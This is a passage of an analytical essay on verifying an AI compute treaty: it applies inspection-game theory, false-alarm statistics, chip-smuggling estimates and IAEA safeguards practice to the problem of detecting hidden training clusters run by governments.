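The first three need an addition to deal with hidden clusters, because nobody can read a sensor in a building they haven't found. For the chips themselves, Baker and colleagues suggest a lock that stops a chip from running forbidden work wherever it is. A cluster of such chips would be useless for cheating even if it stayed hidden. For the taps and sensors, they suggest adding the random chip checks described above or putting a similar lock on the whole server.

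These locks would have to withstand attack by a government that has the chip, and current security features probably would not. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around the technical layers until there is much more research. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools were still not ready in December 2026. A treaty to pause training now would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites.

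### Combining the layers

If the layers work independently, a hidden cluster escapes only if every layer misses it. The chance of that is the product of the separate miss rates, so the chance that at least one of *m* layers finds the cluster is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₘ)

Suppose chip records have a 40% chance of exposing a cluster, evidence from buildings and power 20%, and people 30%. The formula gives a combined chance of 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 66%, which is above the 60% threshold even though each layer alone is well below it.

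Independence is a strong assumption, though, because some clusters tend to evade several layers of detection at once. Chips that a government acquired before the register opened would escape random checks and might also lack the locks and location reports of newer chips. A small, well-guarded project gives off less evidence of every kind.

To see how much this matters, suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful. In the illustrative figures below, each layer's average chance of detection is the same as before.

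| | Chip records | Buildings and power | People | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless project | 70% | 35% | 55% | 91% |
| Careful project | 10% | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 30% | 55% |

The average chance of detection drops from 66% to 55%, which is below the threshold. A government also knows more about its own project than the inspectors do. If it is confident that its project is careful, it will base its decision on a 19% chance of detection, and the average won't deter it. If inspectors also have only an 80% chance of confirming a lead, its risk of being caught falls to 15%.

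Evading one layer can also increase the risk of being caught by another. Baker and colleagues point out that getting around a technical layer may require extra people, such as engineers who tamper with chips, and each of them could talk. The formula for independent layers may therefore understate the chance of detection. This is a good reason to choose layers that depend on different things. A second method of tracking registered chips adds little against an unregistered chip, which an informant might still reveal.

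### What smuggling reveals about chip tracking

No government has yet run a complete international register of AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of these rules by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

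This figure is a weighted average of two Epoch AI estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first estimate, from the export side, Epoch added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for allegations that might be wrong or exaggerated, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, from the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that bypassed them, which gave a median of about 700,000.

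The most uncertain input to Epoch AI's model is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%. Its main text gives the range as 10% to 80%, but a note gives it as 10% to 60%. It drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The 25% is therefore an assumption, and citing it as evidence of how well authorities track chips would be circular.

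Two of the alleged cases, Megaspeed and a US prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for about nine-tenths of the recorded volume. One good investigation can therefore expose much of the traffic, including earlier shipments, but missing one large operation can leave the recorded total far too low. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI based much of its seller model on that work, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is not independent confirmation.

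Researchers have since found another kind of evidence in finished models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 by four Chinese companies contain numerical patterns that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The method needs the model's published parameters, so it can't work on a model that a government keeps to itself. Even when a model is published, the evidence is available only after training has finished.

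The smuggling record doesn't directly show how likely a hidden cluster is to be found under a treaty. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and US officials have no right to inspect data centres there. A treaty could give them that right, which should make detection easier. But many of the known sellers had to advertise to find customers, which a government supplying its own secret project would not have to do. The record does show that controlling a few factories isn't enough to keep track of their chips.

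### How much computing power could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, approaches the problem from the other side and estimates how much compute a state could hide. It is a scenario by a forecasting group that recommends an agreement between the United States and China, which in the story they reach in 2029. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the agreement. This is an 80% confidence range, and it depends on several assumptions:

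- China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement and does so competently.
- The United States carries out the policies in *Plan A* competently.
- China succeeds if the United States gets no *unambiguous* evidence of a violation.

The last assumption allows for strong suspicion, so chips on this scale could still be noticed. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's secret project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world total.

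*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten summary by a blogger who helped write the scenario, says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size and power use of large data centres. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than a best guess. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, writes in the follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

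China would already have all of these chips before the agreement began, so a register started on the day of signing would miss them. Inspectors would have to work backwards from factory and sales records, and the two governments would do well to preserve those records long before they are ready to sign.

The search would also be harder if the agreement's threshold were lower. If an agreement covered only clusters of 100,000 H100s or more, monitors would be looking for sites that use at least as much power as 110,000 American homes. Under the MIRI draft, they might have to find a site that uses only as much power as 860 homes.

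## Ambiguous evidence and false accusations

If a chip register shows that 3,000 chips are missing, a government may have hidden them, or a cloud company may have scrapped them without telling anyone. The inspector has to decide how large a gap justifies an accusation, and any threshold will sometimes lead to a false accusation or a missed violation.

Statisticians face the same problem when they test a hypothesis, and Avenhaus and colleagues base their general framework for inspections on hypothesis testing. The inspector starts from the hypothesis that the state is complying and rejects it if the evidence against it is strong enough. The inspector can err by accusing a state that has complied, which is a false alarm, or by clearing one that has cheated. The false alarm rate, *a*, is the chance that a complying state is accused of cheating.

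### Where to set the alarm

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) describes a test of this kind that nuclear inspectors have long used. Inspectors take the stock of nuclear material at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the stock at the end. Because of measurement errors, the two figures seldom match exactly even when the plant's operator is honest, so inspectors raise an alarm only if the gap exceeds a set level.

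A chip register could work the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a state diverts 5,000 chips and that errors in the count follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,350 chips.

| Alarm if more than this many chips are missing | False alarm rate | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 10% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 4% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the alarm level reduces either missed violations or false alarms and increases the other, so only a more accurate count can reduce both. A detection probability therefore means little without the false alarm rate, as the political scientist Barry O'Neill pointed out about US practice. In 1979 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, described an intelligence scale that rated verification as "high confidence" if it would detect at least 90% of violations, even though an inspector could detect all of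 them by accusing everyone.

### A cheat who knows the test

An ordinary statistical test assumes that nobody has arranged the data to defeat it. A state that knew the alarm level was 3,000 chips could take 1,000 a year for five years. Each annual count would have only about a 20% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 10% for a state that had taken nothing.

Avenhaus and Zamir treat this as a game. For a given false alarm rate, the state chooses the pattern of diversion that is hardest to detect, and the inspector chooses the test that does best against it. If speed doesn't matter, the inspector's best test is to ignore the annual results and add up the gaps over the whole period. If all the error comes from the stock counts, the errors in the intermediate counts cancel out, and the five-year total is as accurate as the figure for a single year. The chance of detecting the 5,000 missing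 chips is then 80% again, though the alarm may come years after the first diversion.

In this model, payoffs affect only the choice of false alarm rate, not which test is best at a given rate. Engineers could therefore design a test for compute declarations while governments still disagree about how much a secret lead is worth.

### Punishing the innocent

The basic threshold of *G*/(*G*+*P*) assumed that a complying state had nothing to fear. Suppose instead that it is wrongly accused with probability *a* and then suffers the full penalty. Complying is now worth −*aP* on average, while cheating is still worth (1−*p*)*G* − *pP*. The state complies if

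−*aP* > (1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*

or, after moving the penalties to one side,

(*p* − *a*)*P* > (1 − *p*)*G*

The detection probability therefore has to exceed (*G* + *aP*)/(*G* + *P*). If the gain equals the penalty, a false alarm rate of 10% raises the threshold from 50% to 55%. In the running example, where *G* is 6 and *P* is 4, it rises from 60% to 64%.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. Deterrence depends on the difference *p* − *a*, where *p* is the state's risk of punishment if guilty and *a* is its risk if innocent. If the inspector accused every state, that difference would be zero.

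In the running example, an alarm level of 4,000 chips deters the state because it gives a 67% chance of detection, and deterrence requires 62%. A level of 5,000 chips fails to deter because it gives only a 50% chance, and deterrence requires 61%. Avenhaus shows that an inspector that can commit itself should announce the lowest false alarm rate that still deters, which here is about 3%, with the alarm level at roughly 4,300 chips. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) recommends a more cautious setting, for the same reason that an inspector should visit slightly more often than the threshold requires. An alarm level of 3,000 or 4,000 chips therefore seems wiser than 4,300.

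Avenhaus also assumes that a false alarm harms a state less than being caught cheating. If a state's loss from a false alarm is *F*, the threshold becomes (*G* + *aF*)/(*G* + *P*). Cutting *F* from 4 to 1 in the example lowers the threshold from 64% to 61%, which removes three-quarters of the increase caused by false alarms. Reducing the penalty for everyone would instead raise the threshold.

### How much an alarm proves

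Most accusations can be wrong even with a false alarm rate of only 10%, if hidden clusters are rare. Suppose the chance of a hidden cluster before any test is 5%. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 involve a hidden cluster and 950 do not. A test with a detection probability of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the 135 alarms point to real cheating.

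The prior can matter as much as the test. An analyst who put the chance of cheating at 20% before the same alarm would put it at 67% afterward. Two governments, or two factions in one government, can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Such a check, if equally accurate, confirms 32 of the 40 correct alarms and only 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so the chance that a party flagged by both checks cheated rises to 77%. But an inspector that waits for several checks to agree will miss more violations. The last column uses the running example's payoffs.

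| Alarms required before accusing | Chance that an accused state has cheated | False alarm rate | Detection probability | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| Two | 77% | 1% | 64% | 60% |
| Three | 96% | 0.1% | 51% | 60% |

Requiring three alarms makes accusations very reliable but no longer deters the state from cheating. A government that insists on near-certainty before accusing anyone may therefore face more cheating.

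As with the layers of detection, checks that share a source of error provide much less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a third of the false alarms come from mistakes in the register, which every recount repeats. A second alarm then raises the chance of cheating only to 46%, and a third alarm leaves it at about 44%.

### Better tests, weaker alarms

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that Reagan administration officials were wrong to aim for arms control verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. A state that knows verification has improved is less likely to cheat. The lower rate of cheating makes an alarm more likely to be false, and this effect can outweigh the test's greater accuracy.

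O'Neill shows this with a model in which the inspector doesn't know how much the state wants to cheat and can't commit in advance to accusing. The test gives one of two signals, "guilty" or "innocent".

| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" signal if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" signal if the state complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
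| Chance of cheating after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

With the better test, a "guilty" signal leaves the inspector completely unsure. The inspector is still much better off, because there is far less cheating and an "innocent" signal is now reassuring.

An alarm becomes less convincing whenever the odds of cheating fall by a larger factor than *p*/*a* rises. In O'Neill's example, the odds fall almost ninefold, while *p*/*a* rises about fivefold, from 1.5 to 7.6.

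We can use this to check whether the result applies to compute. Suppose a new chip register raises detection from 80% to 90% and halves false alarms from 10% to 5%. The cheating rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 2.3% before an alarm indicated less than the original 30% chance of cheating. That could happen if the register deterred most potential cheats. But Weissenberger allows for states that will violate a treaty whatever the inspector does. If 3% of governments in this position were like that, the cheating rate could not fall below 3%, and an alarm would become more convincing, indicating a 36% or higher chance of cheating.

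The improvement also has to be public to deter cheating. If an intelligence service secretly finds a better way to spot hidden clusters, its alarms will be more convincing, but the new method won't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

In O'Neill's model, a better test can also lead to more cheating. In one example, the test's detection rate rises from 44% to 46% and its false alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%, yet the chance of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new test works best for a cautious inspector, so the inspector accuses less readily and the state cheats more often. O'Neill compares this to drilling for radioactivity after a suspicious tremor, which nearly eliminates false alarms but may miss some explosions. Visits to suspected data centres could have a similar effect. The increase in cheating is small, though, and an inspector could avoid it by committing in advance to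 an accusation rule that uses the better test both to raise detection and to reduce false alarms.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, reaches another paradoxical result, that the parties use verification technology less often as it improves. The basic inspection game behaves the same way. If the chance that an inspection finds a violation rises from 80% to 95%, the equilibrium inspection rate falls from 75% to 63%, and cheating falls from 12.5% to 10.5%. Inspecting less does no harm if the technology works. But if the inspector cuts its inspections and the true figure is still 80%, overall detection drops to about 50%, well below the 60% threshold. Budget officials should therefore wait for field tests against concealed clusters before counting on savings.

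### Power loads, missing chips and weather forecasts

An unexplained power load is usually weak evidence, because many buildings use a lot of electricity. Suppose inspectors with the same 80% detection probability and 10% false alarm rate examine 100 large power users, one of which is a hidden cluster. They can expect about ten false alarms, so each alarm has only a 7% chance of being right. Scher and Thiergart add that methods for finding underground construction may not be able to tell a data centre from something else.

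Finding no suspicious load on the grid doesn't prove much either. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power a large cluster secretly without using the grid.

Missing chips can be much stronger evidence, but only if the records are good. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways of verifying AI agreements, reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder could probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The paper uses that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The missing chips are poor evidence that such a cluster exists, because no treaty has ever required owners to account for their chips.

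A gap of that size could hide a small diversion. If the count had a standard deviation of 100,000 chips instead of 2,350, a test with a 10% false alarm rate would detect the loss of 5,000 chips only 11% of the time, barely better than accusing states at random. For older chips, inspectors should treat the total as background information and look for specific discrepancies, such as a company that cannot show inspectors the chips it is known to have bought. A new chip missing from its registered address is a much better reason to investigate.

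Large civilian data centres raise a different problem, because the building and its power use may be legitimate. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be suspicious if a major AI company claims to use $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The right level of suspicion depends on how much more often cheats make such claims than honest companies do. A cheat who knows this will declare a more ordinary use, such as serving customers, so a plausible declaration is only slightly reassuring.

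Baker and colleagues also propose checking declared data centres for hidden rooms and using documents from suppliers of other data-centre components. Supplier records would be a good second check on a chip register, since a clerical error in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

### Asking before accusing

Missing chips have a close parallel in arms control. O'Neill recounts that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, US sources worried that the Soviet Union's declared missile inventory did not match CIA production records. An inspectorate that found a similar discrepancy in a chip register could first ask about it confidentially, then request documents, then visit the site, and make a formal accusation only if the doubt remained.

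Suppose the inspectorate asks questions whenever more than 2,000 chips appear to be missing, which gives it a 90% chance of noticing a violation and a 20% chance of questioning a complying state. A follow-up investigation then confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. With both steps, the inspectorate detects 81% of violations and wrongly accuses 1% of complying states. A single test with the alarm set at 3,000 missing chips detects about as many violations but produces ten times as many false accusations.

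One complying state in five would still have to answer questions, so the questions must be routine and impose little burden, which is what a low *F* means in practice. The follow-up also has to rely on evidence that the state can't easily invent. If a government says the missing chips were scrapped, inspectors should ask for the remains or disposal records with serial numbers.

Clarification also makes the inspector's commitment easier to believe. An inspector that expects every alarm to be false will be tempted to ignore alarms, just as it is tempted to skip visits that find nothing. O'Neill doubts that a government would keep a commitment to accuse a state it believed innocent. A commitment to investigate every alarm is much easier to keep, since the government can follow up an alarm it expects to be false and penalize the state only after confirming a violation.

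A guilty state can exploit the same procedure by answering slowly while it moves the chips or finishes its training run. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for each step and let inspectors watch the exits of a suspected building while they wait for an answer.

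## Whether detection comes in time

A government can copy a trained model's files and store them elsewhere. If inspectors close a hidden cluster a week later, the government loses its chips but keeps the model. Late detection may still bring penalties, probably weaker ones, but it no longer takes away the gain from cheating, so *p* includes only timely detection.

A hidden project passes through four stages, and discovery achieves less at each one.

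| Stage | Main evidence | What discovery can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips | Chips missing from the register | Recover the chips before a cluster exists |
| Construction | Building work, power lines, cooling plant | Stop the cluster before it runs |
| Training | Power use, staff who know about the run | Interrupt the run |
| Use | The model's outputs or effects | Punish the state, but not remove the model |

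Nuclear inspectors think in similar terms. The IAEA uses the term "acquisition path" for the steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. On one such path, the state takes spent fuel from a declared site, secretly extracts the plutonium and converts it to metal at an undeclared location. After each step, inspectors have until the end of the path to detect it, so earlier evidence is more useful.

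Training may be the shortest stage of a covert project. At half their rated speed, 5,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than five days, so inspectors would have to find the project before the run began. If the ceiling were a hundred times higher, the same chips would need about 15 months to reach it, giving inspectors a real chance to interrupt the run.

### Spreading a few visits over many periods

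Inspectors rarely have enough visits to cover every period, so they must choose when to visit. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, derived the best procedure for an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events. In the basic game, the inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods. The state can count the inspections and violates at most once. An inspection in the same period always exposes the violation; otherwise, it succeeds.

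Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. The state gets +1 for a successful violation, −1 if the inspector catches it and 0 if it never violates. The second period is easy to solve. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the state violates safely and gets +1. If the inspection is still available, the inspector uses it, so the state complies and gets 0. Putting these results into the first period gives the state's payoffs:

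| First period | State waits | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | +1 | −1 |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0 | +1 |

Let *x* be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. Waiting is worth *x* to the state on average, and violating is worth (1 − *x*) − *x*, or 1 − 2*x*. The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives *x* = 1/3. Either choice is then worth 1/3 to the state, which is the value of the game. The same calculation from the inspector's side shows that the state violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

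Over both periods, the state violates with probability 5/9, and the inspector catches only one violation in five. The state does well because it can wait to see whether the inspector uses the inspection early.

Longer games can be solved backwards in the same way, since each period leads to a shorter game whose value is already known. Von Stengel gives a general formula for the value to the state. If *C*(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* periods out of *n*, and *b* = *P*/*G* is the ratio of the penalty to the gain, the value as a share of *G* is

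*C*(*n*−1, *m*) / [*C*(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + *C*(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m*−1) + … + *C*(*n*, *m*)]

With two periods, one inspection and *b* = 1, the value is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3 as before. With twelve monthly periods and the three annual visits that Moscow offered in 1963, it is 165/299, or about 0.55. With the seven visits that Washington wanted, it falls to about 0.10. The value never reaches zero while there are fewer inspections than periods, because there is always some chance that the inspector will use up the inspections early and leave the state free to cheat undetected.

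Even commitment doesn't solve this problem completely. An inspector that announces its inspection probability can deter all cheating in the one-period game, but von Stengel shows that in the longer game the state complies only as long as inspections remain. In the two-period example, an inspector committed to *x* = 1/3 uses its inspection in the first period one time in three, and the state then violates in the second. That is better than 5/9, but all of these violations succeed. A treaty could avoid the problem by fixing the average rate of inspections instead of their number, with a public random draw in each period. Von Stengel mentions this as a possible extension of the model.

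### Projects that take several steps

Building a hidden cluster may require several violations, such as diverting one batch of chips after another. Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to a state that can commit up to *k* violations, each with a different reward. If the inspector catches a violation, the game ends, but the state keeps its earlier rewards. The game could model a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the largest reward comes from the theft that gives the state enough for a bomb.

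If the successive rewards are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the top line of the formula becomes

*r*₁*C*(*n*−1, *m*) + *r*₂*C*(*n*−2, *m*) + … + *r*ₖ*C*(*n*−*k*, *m*)

and the bottom line stays the same. Take three periods, one inspection and *b* = 1. If a single diversion is enough to earn a reward of 1, the game is worth 2/4, or 1/2, to the state. If the state needs two diversions and only the second brings the reward, the game is worth 1/4. The extra step halves the value of trying, even though the model assumes that a state caught at the first step suffers nothing worse than the end of its project.

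The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the state intends or what they are worth. It also doesn't depend on whether an undetected violation has already happened, which a real inspector wouldn't know. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, a condition that a treaty with fixed sanctions would not meet exactly. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, nevertheless consider this model, in which the violator stops once caught, a better model of arms control than one in which the violator carries on.

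The main weakness of these games as models of compute declarations is that a violation in them lasts one period and leaves no trace. An undeclared cluster stays in place for months, so inspectors who miss it in March may still find it in June.

### A race between the inspectors and the project

A simple timing model treats discovery as a constant risk. Let *h* be the detection rate per month and *T* the number of months from the first diversion of chips to a finished model. The chance that the project stays hidden throughout is exp(−*hT*), so the chance that inspectors find it in time is

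*p* = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

The mean time to detection is 1/*h*. Deterrence requires *p* to exceed *G*/(*G* + *P*), which means that exp(−*hT*) must be less than *P*/(*G* + *P*). Taking logarithms gives

*hT* > ln(1 + *G*/*P*)

In the running example, where *G* is 6 and *P* is 4, the right-hand side is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the mean time to detection is 24 months, inspectors deter only projects that take longer than about 22 months.

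| Length of project | Chance of timely detection if the mean time is 24 months | Longest mean time that would deter the state |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 39% | 13 months |
| 24 months | 63% | 26 months |
| 36 months | 78% | 39 months |

An inspectorate that is adequate against a slow project can therefore be nearly useless against a fast one. A state could respond by building faster, but that may make the project easier to detect. If doubling the number of chips halved the length of the project and doubled the detection rate, *hT* would not change. Building faster helps the state evade detection only if the detection rate rises by a smaller factor than the project's length falls.

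Inspectors also need time after the first discovery to confirm it, and governments need time to act. If this takes *R* months, only discoveries in the first *T* − *R* months are early enough, and the formula becomes

*p* = 1 − exp(−*h*(*T* − *R*))

If detection takes 24 months on average, a six-month response time lowers the chance of stopping a 24-month project from 63% to 53%, which is below the 60% threshold. For a 12-month project, the chance falls from 39% to 22%, and a six-month project is over before anyone can respond. Shortening the response by a month raises the chance of stopping a project exactly as much as lengthening the project by a month would, which strengthens the case for procedural deadlines.

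### Why the detection rate would change

Inspectors are more likely to find a project at some stages than at others. The formula can allow for this by replacing *hT* with the sum of each stage's rate multiplied by its length. Suppose a state spends six months diverting chips at a detection rate of 3% a month, twelve months building at 2% and four months training at 6%. The sum is 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.66, and the chance of timely detection is 48%. If the state had set aside its chips before the register opened, the first term would disappear and the chance would fall to 38%.

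Some projects are also easier to detect than others. Suppose half of them are careless, with a mean time to detection of 12 months, and half are careful, with a mean time of 120 months. Over six months, inspectors would find 22% of them on average, the same as in a constant-rate model with a mean time of 24 months. Over 36 months they would find only 60%, compared with 78% in the constant-rate model, because they find most of the careless projects early and the ones that remain are mostly careful. A record of quick discoveries is therefore a poor guide to how soon inspectors will find a project that has already stayed hidden for two years.

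The rate could rise instead if more people joined the project or inspectors got better at searching.

Some evidence is also visible for only a short time. The IAEA allows for this by calculating the chance that a check takes place while the evidence is visible, and the chance that the check then detects it. Suppose a trench for power cables stays open for three months, and analysts examine satellite images of each area once a year on a random date. They have a 25% chance of looking while the trench is open. If they recognise an open trench 80% of the time, the overall chance of detection is 20%. Missing chips can be detected for much longer, because they stay missing at every later count unless the state puts them back.

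### Random or scheduled inspections

Suppose inspectors count a state's registered chips every 1 January, and the count always reveals a diversion. A state that starts a six-month project on 2 January will finish before the next count, so it has no risk of being caught in time. If the counts came at random, at a constant rate averaging one a year, the risk would be 39%. For an 18-month project, however, the annual count is certain to expose the diversion in time, while random counts have only a 78% chance of doing so. Scheduled counts work better if the gap between them, plus the time needed to respond, is shorter than the fastest possible project. Random counts work better against projects shorter than that combined time.

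Whether detection comes in time depends on the inspector's goal, which Avenhaus and Krieger describe in two ways. The inspector can try to minimise the time between a violation and its discovery, or it can face a critical deadline after which discovery no longer counts as success. The deadline fits an AI model better, because a state can copy the model before inspectors discover the violation.

In one critical-deadline model, by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, both sides fix their plans at the start, and the inspector can raise false alarms or miss violations. Its simplest case has two periods and one inspection, like the example from Dresher's game, but the state can't observe the inspector before deciding when to cheat. If the inspector chooses the period by tossing a coin and never makes mistakes, a violation in either period has a 50% chance of success. With payoffs of +1 for success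 and −1 for detection, a violation is worth zero on average, compared with 1/3 when the state can watch the inspector. If the inspection misses 20% of violations in the period it covers, the chance of detection falls to 40% and cheating again has a positive average payoff.

Avenhaus and Krieger associate unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance, whereas a state will almost certainly notice inspectors on site. Much of the search for hidden clusters could be unobservable, since the state doesn't see analysts studying satellite images or comparing chip records. But secrecy matters less when checks are rare. Hiding the checks reduces the value of cheating only from 0.55 to 0.50 when there are three in twelve months, but from 0.10 to zero when there are seven.

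*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies when a regulator should pay to inspect a firm whose quality depends partly on its effort. If the regulator mainly wants to encourage effort, random inspections at a constant rate are best, because the firm never has a safe period in which to relax. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect on fixed dates, far enough apart for quality to have changed. When both aims matter, it should leave each firm alone for a period after an inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

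The argument for random inspections applies only partly to hidden clusters. An inspection in this model reveals the firm's current quality, so a restaurant that expects a visit on Monday can clean its kitchen on Sunday. Knowing the date of a chip count helps a government less, because it can't undo the diversion of 5,000 chips as easily. But it can stop a training run for a day, so checks for forbidden training at declared sites need to be unpredictable.

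*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that when the inspected party discloses its own breaches, inspections on a fixed schedule achieve the most compliance. This could apply to a cloud company that reports missing chips, but is unlikely to apply to a government that has hidden them.

Nuclear inspectors combine the two approaches. At fuel fabrication plants under IAEA inspection, the operator continually submits operating data to an electronic "mailbox", and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice to check the data. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether a visit is coming. Data centres could report the locations of their chips in the same way. The IAEA also inspects several sites at once so that a state can't move material between them and have it counted twice. A chip register would need the same precaution, because a state could borrow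 chips from one data centre to fill a gap at another.

### The nuclear inspectorate's goals

IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are meant to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". The agreement that set this objective didn't define its terms. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, writes that an advisory group proposed numerical values for them in 1977. The group called these values provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, not requirements.

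The IAEA's 2001 glossary bases its timeliness goals roughly on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
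| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For material accounting, the 2001 glossary sets detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), with a false alarm rate of 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50% for sampling and gives 1% as a typical false alarm rate. It warns that inspectors may not achieve the stated detection probability, because measurements can miss a defect.

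Cochran accepts the shortest conversion time, the 7–10 days that a prepared state would need. The United States made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month detection goal is longer than that. Cochran also argues that both periods are far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, since the IAEA would not have time to report to its board and then to the UN Security Council. In the timing model, this means *R* is larger than *T*, which better detection can't change. Governments would have to make the project take longer, for instance by denying states the most dangerous material.

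According to Cochran, the IAEA also inspected less often than the goals required, because it had limited resources and faced resistance from member states. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, adds that the calculations covered hundreds of very low-risk facilities, and finds little evidence that the agency has prevented a diversion in time. This finding is weak evidence about deterrence, because if a state decided not to cheat, there would be no diversion to prevent.

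Since 2014 the IAEA has developed its inspection plans state by state, taking into account each country's nuclear industry and its possible acquisition paths. This makes sense because the deterrence threshold also differs between states.

### Equivalent goals for compute

A compute treaty would need its own significant quantity, which would have to combine computing power with time rather than just count chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb whenever a state obtains it, but the output of a cluster depends on how long it runs. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 780 H100s for one month or 65 for a year.

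A significant quantity for compute would also have to shrink as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, about 87 H100s could do the work of today's 780 after two years. Cochran's organisation has argued that the IAEA's quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, but the amount of plutonium a given design needs doesn't shrink every year.

Negotiators could borrow the IAEA's cautious assumption that a state has already built and tested everything except the part that needs the diverted material. For compute, they would assume that the building, power supply and software are ready before the first chip is diverted. The conversion time would then be little more than the time needed to install the chips and train the model.

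Suppose the fastest project takes 12 months under this assumption and governments need four months to respond. Inspectors then have eight months to find it. With a constant detection rate, the 60% threshold requires a mean time to detection of less than 8.7 months. The IAEA's "high" level of 90% would require less than 3.5 months.

Inspectors could probably meet such a goal for registered chips by repeating their random checks every month. For unregistered chips, negotiators would have to estimate the detection rate from other evidence a project leaves.

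## What a secret lead would be worth

The running example used 6 for the gain from cheating, *G*, without justification. A government considering a hidden cluster would have to estimate *G* from guesses about its own project, and the inspector would have to guess the government's estimate.

### The parts of the gain

A secret project pays off only if it produces a real lead, the lead lasts for a while and the state can turn it into something it wants. These parts multiply, since a zero in any of them makes the others worthless. The state then subtracts what the project costs and the harm it expects if the project goes wrong:

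*G* = *s* × *y* × *v* − *K* − *zD*

| Part | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chance that the project produces a real lead if nobody discovers it in time | 40% |
| *y* | Years the lead lasts | 2 |
| *v* | Value of each year of lead | 10 |
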